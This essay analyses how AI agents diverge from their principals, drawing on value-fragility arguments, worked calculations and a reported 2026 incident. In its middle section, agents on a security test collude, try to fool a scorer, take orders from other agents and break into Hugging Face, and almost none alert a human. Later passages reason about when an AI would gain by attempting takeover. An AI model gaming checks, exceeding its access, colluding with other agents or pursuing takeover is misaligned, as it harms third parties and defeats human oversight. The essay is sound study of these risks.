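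A commenter in the 2024 thread had a more basic objection to treating models as characters. If you ask an assistant to answer as Abraham Lincoln, you can't rely on Lincoln's kindness to predict what it will do, because it isn't Lincoln. The commenter compared the assistant to a *shoggoth* (a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories) pretending to be Lincoln. Evolution gave people concepts like kindness and reciprocity, and a machine built in another way might not think with them.

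A reader answered that the machine wouldn't need to. As long as it was trying to follow the instruction, it would perform kindness using a rough model of what people mean by the word, as an actor uses a rough model of a murderer to play one. The first commenter accepted the comparison but pointed out that actors behave differently off the set. We learn nothing about Lincoln from how the actor playing him behaves with his family or when the police detain him. In the same way, a model playing Lincoln might do well with his famous speeches but go wrong if asked for his views on twenty-first-century art, or if the request contained one of the odd strings of text that make some models malfunction.

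The actor comparison also has a weakness. An actor has a life off the set, with a family and bills to pay, which explains what he does when filming stops. Saying that a language model is "pretending" assumes that it has a comparable private self, which nobody has established. When a model behaves strangely on an unusual input, it may just have had too little training on similar inputs, rather than be showing its true nature.

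Gurnee and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model's internal state can differ from what the character displays, as with the hidden "panic". They also suggest that a trait such as honesty can help guide what the model does. If traits help produce behaviour, we can often use them to predict it, as we do with people, but we should trust those predictions less in situations unlike anything in the model's training.

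### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a scientist from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

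The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at computer security. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and was told that any other route would count as a failure. But an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks could not be done that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they could work out the required answer to any task.

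The agents didn't hand in the answers, because they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They then put much of their effort into finding ways to fool it. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that checked their methods, so the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had.

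The investigators had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
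| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for around 60 of them, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. This differs somewhat from The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which reported before the investigation that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. The investigators note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that they had no time to check the labels closely.

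Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was part of its task, and many agents acknowledged that it wasn't. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

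### Is this how employees cheat?

A call-centre manager might tell a worker to solve callers' problems, while software rates her by how many calls she marks as "resolved". If a third of the problems have no solution, she may start marking hopeless calls that way even though she knows what the manager means by "resolved", especially if everyone at the neighbouring desks does it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's warning about rewarding whatever is easiest to count applies to her as much as to a machine.

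Like her, the agents faced targets that were often impossible, knew that a good score was different from doing the job, and took what other agents were doing as a reason to continue. A manager who had seen staff game their ratings would have better predicted what happened in ExploitGym than one who worried only about whether the agents understood the instructions. Some readers of the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, similarly argued that impossible tasks are well known to produce this kind of cheating and that the test should be retired.

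The comparison is weaker when we look at motive. The woman in the call centre cheats to get her bonus, and if that is her only motive, she has no reason to give it up for strangers. Many of the agents, however, shared their discoveries freely, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the result. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by this "rational sacrifice".

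People also make sacrifices for their colleagues, but colleagues usually have some history together, and these agents had been in contact for days at most. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so their loyalty may have been a useful habit from training that they applied where nobody wanted it.

No agent tried to alert a human, and a search of about 1,300 records found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. If each of 700 employees in a similar conspiracy had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. The agents had no obvious person to tell, which accounts for some of the difference, although they didn't look for one either. They were also nearly all copies of two models, with about 95% coming from one of them, so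 they lacked much of the variation that a principal relies on when expecting somebody in a large group of people to speak up.

All of this evidence depends on the agents' written reasoning, which may not show why they acted as they did. The models in Turpin and colleagues' experiment also gave irrelevant reasons for choosing a suspect. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the model behind most of the attack, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

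### How many failures come from misunderstood words?

None of the three documented failures described here seems to have come from a misunderstood word. The table sorts them, along with Soares's imaginary jailer, by the three sources of failure.

| Case | Did the agent misunderstand the request? | Source of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that cheat when told to | No | None of the three, because the principal gets what she asked for |
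| A model trained on insecure code that recommends murder | Apparently not | Closest to a value difference |
| Agents that broke into Hugging Face | No, many acknowledged that it was out of scope | Non-compliance, with a value difference behind it |
| The AI that drugs people to make them happy (imaginary) | No, it could explain what people mean | Concept mismatch, but in its goal and not in its use of the word |

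The Hugging Face case could go in the same category as the jailer, since training may have taught the agents to pursue "whatever the scorer passes" when their developers meant "the task, done properly". But the test for the spoiled pan was to tell the friend what the film was and see whether he was horrified. The agents already had the equivalent information, and most of them carried on.

Other incidents support the same conclusion. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to. It also says that METR knew of no agents, outside artificial scenarios, taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. So the agents were usually trying to get through the task at hand, as are most employees who cut corners.

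We can't use these cases to estimate how common misunderstandings are, because investigators look for misconduct. If an AI system misreads "tidy up my files" and deletes the wrong folder, probably no one will write a report about it. Misread requests could therefore far outnumber deliberate violations and still be missing from the public record.

The pan example is a poor model for the serious failures that appear there, though. Explaining the rules more clearly would have done little to stop agents that had already acknowledged breaking them. The call centre example is a better model of the Hugging Face attack. It is also about people, but it involves motives and incentives, whereas the pan example involves concepts. Neither example would have given anyone reason to expect that training a model to program badly would make it advise people to commit murder.

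A misunderstanding may still have played some part in July. A quarter of the sampled agents gave an assignment from another agent as a reason for joining. If they took those messages as legitimate orders, they were mistaken about who their principal was, as a new employee might be when a confident colleague starts giving instructions. Researchers could test this by telling agents beforehand that messages from other agents carry no authority and seeing whether fewer join.

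## How much difference is too much when the agent is powerful?

People could still have switched off the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Yudkowsky was asked in 2024 about an agent that nobody can stop. If such an agent does what it is told, but attaches slightly different concepts to the words, does the harm stay small or grow with the agent's power?

Most arguments about this are phrased in terms of values, but they also apply to concepts. If an agent's idea of a good life differs from its principal's, it can faithfully try to give her a good life and still pursue something other than what she has in mind.

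### When one value is missing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail. Each of his examples removes one part of human values. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted our feelings, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, would feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

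Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily see its goal as pointless and change it, because it would have to judge the goal by some standard, and the human standard exists only in human brains. He also doesn't think every successful mind would need boredom, which we have because evolution happened to make us that way. Someone who only wanted the best possible lunch would try cafés for as long as the search was worthwhile, then eat the same meal at the same table every day.

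He says that there is more than one value whose loss would destroy all the others, not that every change would be fatal. Joe Carlsmith observes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that people often draw a broader lesson, that extreme optimization for *any* slightly wrong set of values leads to a worthless outcome.

The best general argument Carlsmith knows for the broader lesson is called *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good guide once people try hard to maximize it. Two sets of values may agree about all the familiar options, but a powerful agent searches far beyond those. The option it finds that scores highest on its own values may be no better for its principal than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of the earth's atoms would contain no people. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, and says someone still has to explain when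 and why the agreement breaks down.

### Other people's values

That argument also applies to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experiences, or with pleasant experiences that have no contact with reality. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would ruin the future if they controlled it. Carlsmith also imagines two people who both want to fill the universe with pleasure but disagree slightly about which pleasure is best. Each might regard the other's universe as a waste.

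Anyone who follows this reasoning to its conclusion will trust nobody else with great power. They can't trust their own future selves with it either, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith is showing where the premises lead if nothing is added to them, not stating his own view.

One response is to accept that nearly all of us would be ruinous to one another as all-powerful dictators. A reader of the essay cheerfully accepted this, writing that he would get nothing from handing part of the future to an average person's ideal values, the same as he would get from handing it to a machine that makes paperclips. On this view, Yudkowsky is doomed even with a faithful human agent, and the danger from AI comes mainly from unchecked power.

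Others hope that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient claim that nobody has defended. A follow-up, *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith 2024), separates the question of whether people's values would converge from the question of whether small differences in values are ruinous, which is what fragility means. Ordinary differences between people lead to ruin only if they both survive reflection and leave people with values that are incompatible. Carlsmith guesses that slightly different versions of one person would often converge, and that many other people's ideal futures would look pretty great to him.

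One can also reject fragility itself, as Hanson does in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He reads the book as arguing that we can predict little from a mind's training about what it will want once it is powerful, so its future will hold little we value. He objects that selection and culture will change our descendants too, so the same argument would imply that their future will also hold little we value.

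An unsigned reply under his post compares values to the design of an engine, which a good engineer can change without breaking the engine but random changes would ruin. Likewise, people who love fun deliberately raise others who love it. I think this answers part of Hanson's objection, but nobody designed most of the changes in human values since the Middle Ages, and many of us are glad they happened.

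### What a wider search does

Some small calculations help to show when a difference becomes ruinous. Suppose an agent picks one option out of *N* for its principal. The options' values to her follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent's ratings follow the same curve and have a correlation of *r* with hers. If it picks the option it rates highest, she can expect

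expected value to her = r × E_N

where E_N is what she would expect if she could search all *N* options herself. It is about 1.54 for 10 options, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million.

| Options searched | Agent shares her values (r = 1) | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

The shortfall grows as the agent searches more options. For the agent with a correlation of 0.5, it rises from about 0.8 with ten options to about 2.4 with a million. But the principal is still better off with each larger search. She even does better with this agent searching a million options than with a perfectly loyal one that can search only ten.

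This reassuring result depends on how the agent's errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, enormous errors almost never happen. Suppose instead that the agent's rating is the option's true value to her plus an unrelated error that is usually small but occasionally huge, and that the chance of the error exceeding *x* is 1/x³ for any *x* above 1. This agent's ratings have a correlation of about 0.76 with hers, so it looks much better than the agent whose correlation was 0.5.

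With 10 options, the principal can expect the agent's pick to be worth about 1.1. With 1,000 options that falls to about 0.4, and with a million to only about 0.04. The largest of a million such errors is typically around 100, while hardly any option is worth more than 5, so the agent nearly always picks the option it overestimates most. Similarly, if an investor searched a million funds for the highest reported return, the fund she found would probably be fraudulent.

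If the principal tested both agents on choices among ten options, she would hire the wrong one, because the agent with occasional huge errors does better when there are few options (1.1 against 0.8) but far worse when there are many.

These errors wipe out nearly all her gain, but they don't leave her worse off than a random choice would. A random choice is tolerable when someone is picking lunch, but it would not be when someone is rearranging the planet. The calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to her values. If the agent tends to overrate most the options she would hate, she will do worse than chance.

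### Caring too little and not caring at all

A second calculation is about dividing resources. An agent spends a household's budget on food, *x*, and medicine, *y*, and the principal's wellbeing is

ln x + ln y

The logarithms mean that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and that having no food or no medicine at all is intolerable. She would spend half on each. Her agent gives food a weight of 0.6 and medicine 0.4, and divides the money accordingly. Her loss is

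2 ln 0.5 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.4 = ln (0.25/0.24) ≈ 0.04

The agent's bias is as bad for the principal as losing 2% of the budget would be, whether the agent manages $100 or $100 billion.

Now suppose the agent gives medicine no weight. It spends everything on food, and *y* falls to its minimum. If the minimum is zero, her loss has no limit, and no amount of food will make up for it.

| Agent's weight on medicine | Equivalent to losing this share of the budget |
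|---|---|
| 50% (the same as hers) | 0% |
| 40% | 2% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 1% | 80% |
| None | All of it |

A difference in how an agent and its principal weight the same concerns can stay harmless as the agent gains power, but a missing concern doesn't. An agent that cares even slightly about medicine will buy more of it as the budget grows, while one that doesn't care at all will sell the last aspirin to buy rice. The nephew had no concern for his aunt's letters, and only his limited power kept the loss to one shoebox.

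In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several features of the world, which compete for limited resources, and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. They prove that if the robot reaches a stable state, every feature its goal leaves out has fallen to its lowest possible level.

Leaving features out of the robot's goal isn't always disastrous, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it is when two conditions hold. First, any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or bad for the person. Second, at least one of the omitted features must be able to fall low enough. The robot will then eventually push her wellbeing below any given level, whichever features its goal includes and however it searches.

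Their example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the wellbeing of the community. Because space and attention are limited, the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. If each score is 5, the four scores total 20. If the goal mentions only the first two and the others fall to zero, the highest possible total is about 14. When the researchers ran the example, the total rose at first, which the designers could have mistaken for lasting success, then levelled off and fell quickly.

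A guaranteed minimum would help. Suppose the law required the household's agent to spend at least $1 on medicine. With a budget of $100, the principal's wellbeing would be about 4.6, out of a possible 7.8. With $10,000, it would be 9.2. Her wellbeing would still be far below the maximum for that budget, but it would now rise as the agent got richer.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stronger protection, in which the robot may not change any feature that its goal omits. Any progress it makes on its goal then benefits the person too. But the designers have to protect a long list of things they haven't thought of. The paper also considers letting the person revise the goal at regular intervals. This can work in the paper's model, but a powerful enough robot could refuse the revisions.

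### How a small difference becomes a large one

The boundary between caring too little and not caring at all is less firm than the table suggests. It depends partly on whether the agent values additional spending on a good less as it buys more. Suppose the household's agent gives food a weight of 0.51 and medicine 0.49, but values the thousandth dollar of food as much as the first. It will always prefer to spend the next dollar on food, so the principal gets no medicine, even though the agent's weights are closer to hers than 0.6 and 0.4 were.

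If her appetite worked the same way, the mistake would be mild. Suppose she gave food a weight of 0.49 and medicine 0.51. An all-food budget would give her about 4% less value than the best budget of the same size, however large the budget was. The disaster comes from pairing an agent that never tires of one thing with a principal who can't do without another. Carlsmith points out that the paperclip maximizer, the standard example of a misaligned AI, has such an appetite, since it wants the trillionth paperclip as much as the first.

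A small misplaced weight in an agent's reward can also do great damage when timing matters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose reward gives a little credit for a useful intermediate step as well as for the goal. For example, a woman might value a trip to see the northern lights at 100. Each trip takes 1,000 days of saving, so going whenever she can is worth 0.1 a day on average. Her agent correctly values the trip at 100, but it also values having the full cost of the trip in the bank at 5 a day. It will never let her leave, because keeping her at home with full savings earns it fifty times as much as letting her travel whenever she can.

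The stepping stone gets only a twentieth of the goal's reward, as in the paper's own example. People make this mistake too. Misers treat money in much the same way, and other people have long known about them.

A concept mismatch can have the same effect even if the agent's weights match its principal's. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes a goal that gives the right things the wrong importance from one that uses different things to stand for the same concept. Suppose the household's agent and its principal both give medicine half the weight, but the agent's concept of medicine includes vitamin sweets. If the only shop the agent can reach is a small pharmacy that sells no sweets, nobody will notice the difference. Once it has access to every supplier in the world, it may find that sweets are by far the cheapest "medicine" and buy nothing else.

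Like Soares's imaginary jailer, the agent kept the same concept as it gained power. But it also gained options where its concept differed from its principal's, and a reason to choose those options.

### Do AI systems leave out more than people do?

People have similar bodies and needs, so we might expect them to want much the same things in different proportions, like the agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. An AI might instead lack one of our concerns entirely. If so, it would be much more dangerous than another person, even if the two scored equally well on a test of similarity.

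Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that AI systems will leave out much of what humans value. She compares boredom, the value missing in Yudkowsky's example, to a nose missing from a picture of a face. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom. But a system that learns from a huge number of photographs almost never produces a face without a nose, so one that learns human values from examples may not omit boredom either. Grace can't describe a set of values that is close enough to ours for training to produce it but would still be disastrous, and she asks whether it would be a disaster if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice.

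She also argues that human values are a region, not a single point. People would probably still differ after much reflection, and even one person might reach different values depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell inside that region, she would have no more reason to fear it than to fear a future shaped by some other person's values. But Grace allows that the safe distance could be zero in some directions, as it is when an AI's values leave out something people care about.

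In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers her objections, or that they disappear if the argument for AI risk is stated slightly differently. I think Grace's comparison with faces is more reassuring about an AI that imitates people than about one that searches for the best way to reach a goal. A system that draws a typical face stays close to its examples. Extremal Goodhart is about the highest-scoring option in an enormous search, and the image that a program rates as the most face-like of all possible images might not be a face.

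Her comparison is also about what a system learns, and language models seem to know about nearly all our concerns. The important question here is how much weight they give those concerns in their decisions. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew the attack was outside their task, but gave that too little weight to stop.

People leave more out of their values than a comparison of weights suggests. Two people may both want food, safety and affection, but each mostly wants them for himself and his family. Carlsmith notes that complete egoists are badly misaligned with each other for this reason, however alike they are. If we count a ruler's own safety and a stranger's safety as separate items, a selfish ruler may give the stranger's no weight.

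Leopold II of Belgium controlled the Congo Free State as a private possession from 1885 to 1908, and his regime forced people to gather rubber and ivory. Historians disagree about how many died, but many estimates run into the millions. Leopold understood death much as other people do. But his officials had quotas for rubber and none for keeping people alive, and the people who suffered had almost no means of correcting him.

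People who gain absolute power are not a representative sample of humanity, so their behavior can't tell us how an ordinary person would use it. Power may also change those who have it. For this reason, one reader of Carlsmith's essay distrusted even his present self with absolute power, adding that he knew how to think carefully about values only alongside equals who could argue back.

But even the worst rulers have had limits that an AI might not have. They depended on labourers, soldiers and tax collectors. They also grew old, and could lose the support of those around them. Most wanted a good life for somebody, if only their own families. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people, given unlimited power, would do far better than filling the universe with paperclips. Nobody has had unlimited power, so we can't confirm this from history, but history does show that sharing human concepts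 and needs isn't enough to make a powerful agent safe.

### Living among stronger agents

Most of us live happily among strangers who don't share our exact values. Laws, incentives and other people stop them from becoming dictators, so we mostly don't have to find out what they would do with that much power. Carlsmith concludes that alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power.

In a January 2024 comment on *An even deeper atheism*, Matthew Barnett made a related argument about population growth. Each new person whose values differ from his reduces his share of the world's power, so if adding powerful agents with different values were bad for him, he should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion. He doesn't think he would be better off in the smaller world, and he suspects he wouldn't be better off without added AIs either. He doubts that his values would fare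 better in a world of 8 billion people than in one of 80 billion agents with human-level abilities, 90% of them AIs.

A larger population brings more trade and invention, so each person may have a smaller share of a much larger total. But Barnett acknowledges that this depends on what the AIs are like. He would worry if they were warlike, poorly integrated into human culture or inclined to band together against people.

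One reader replied that people also care about each other for their own sake. He thought that about 1% of people treat others purely as means, that they already do enough damage, and that the result would be horrifying if 90% of people were like that. Barnett answered that most of the world already runs on self-interest, and that a selfish baker still has good reason to sell bread.

Another reader imagined a world where everyone wants tasty food for themselves and doesn't care if others starve. They would all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. None of them needs to be in charge, as long as the AI gives some weight to what each of them wants. In the household budget example, this is the difference between giving a person's wants a small weight and giving them none.

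Barnett went further in a comment under Carlsmith's follow-up. The rest of humanity is billions of times more powerful than one selfish man and doesn't share his values, yet it usually lets him keep his house and live as he likes. Barnett hopes that AIs would treat us similarly even if they were collectively that much more powerful than us. I find this less reassuring than he does. The rest of humanity isn't a single agent, and nearly everyone in it relies on the rules that protect the selfish man. AIs might keep such rules among themselves without extending them to us, much as people don't extend their property rights to wild animals.

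A commenter in another discussion gave two reasons to treat people well even if you don't care about them. They work better for you, and they can make trouble if you treat them badly. Both reasons could disappear if AIs did all the work and people could no longer resist them. Having many AIs instead of one wouldn't necessarily help. Carlsmith imagines a world divided among AIs that want staples, thumbtacks and other office supplies, where nobody wants anything we would recognize as good.

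Grace thinks the argument for AI doom would also apply to large companies. They pursue goals that don't match ours and can do things no individual could, but people mostly keep them under some control. She says that if companies are safe because they are made of people, or because they aren't clever enough, then anyone arguing for AI doom needs to state those conditions and show that AI doesn't meet them.

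She also points out that taking over the world is a very inefficient way to get most things. One of her own goals is "some good romance", and she has never found conquering the universe a sensible way to pursue it. Conquest might be easier for an AI than for her, but how much easier is an empirical question.

The follow-up by Carlsmith helps to put this in numbers. Suppose an AI would value a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and a world that people continue to run at *b*. If its chance of success is *p*, it gains by trying when

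p > b

An AI that gets 95% of what it wants from a human-run world (*b* = 0.95) gains by trying to take control only if its chance of success is above 95%. If success is 99.9% certain, even an AI that already gets 99% of what it wants gains by trying. The difference in values, 1 − *b*, is therefore tolerable only if it is no larger than the chance that people could stop the AI. As the AI becomes more powerful relative to people, the tolerable difference shrinks towards zero.

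If values are fragile in both directions, *b* could be close to zero, because a world arranged to suit people would be nearly worthless to the AI. *b* would be high for an AI that could get almost everything it wanted from a small share of the world's resources, and people could raise it by credibly promising such a share. But a high *b* wouldn't be enough against an AI that was certain to win and wanted the last 1%.

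The calculation leaves out what the AI would have to do to take over. Carlsmith treats this as a separate factor, because an AI might object to lying or violence even when they would help it gain power. He adds that an AI with many possible routes to power might find one it doesn't object to. Still, most people rule out robbing their neighbours without calculating the odds of success.
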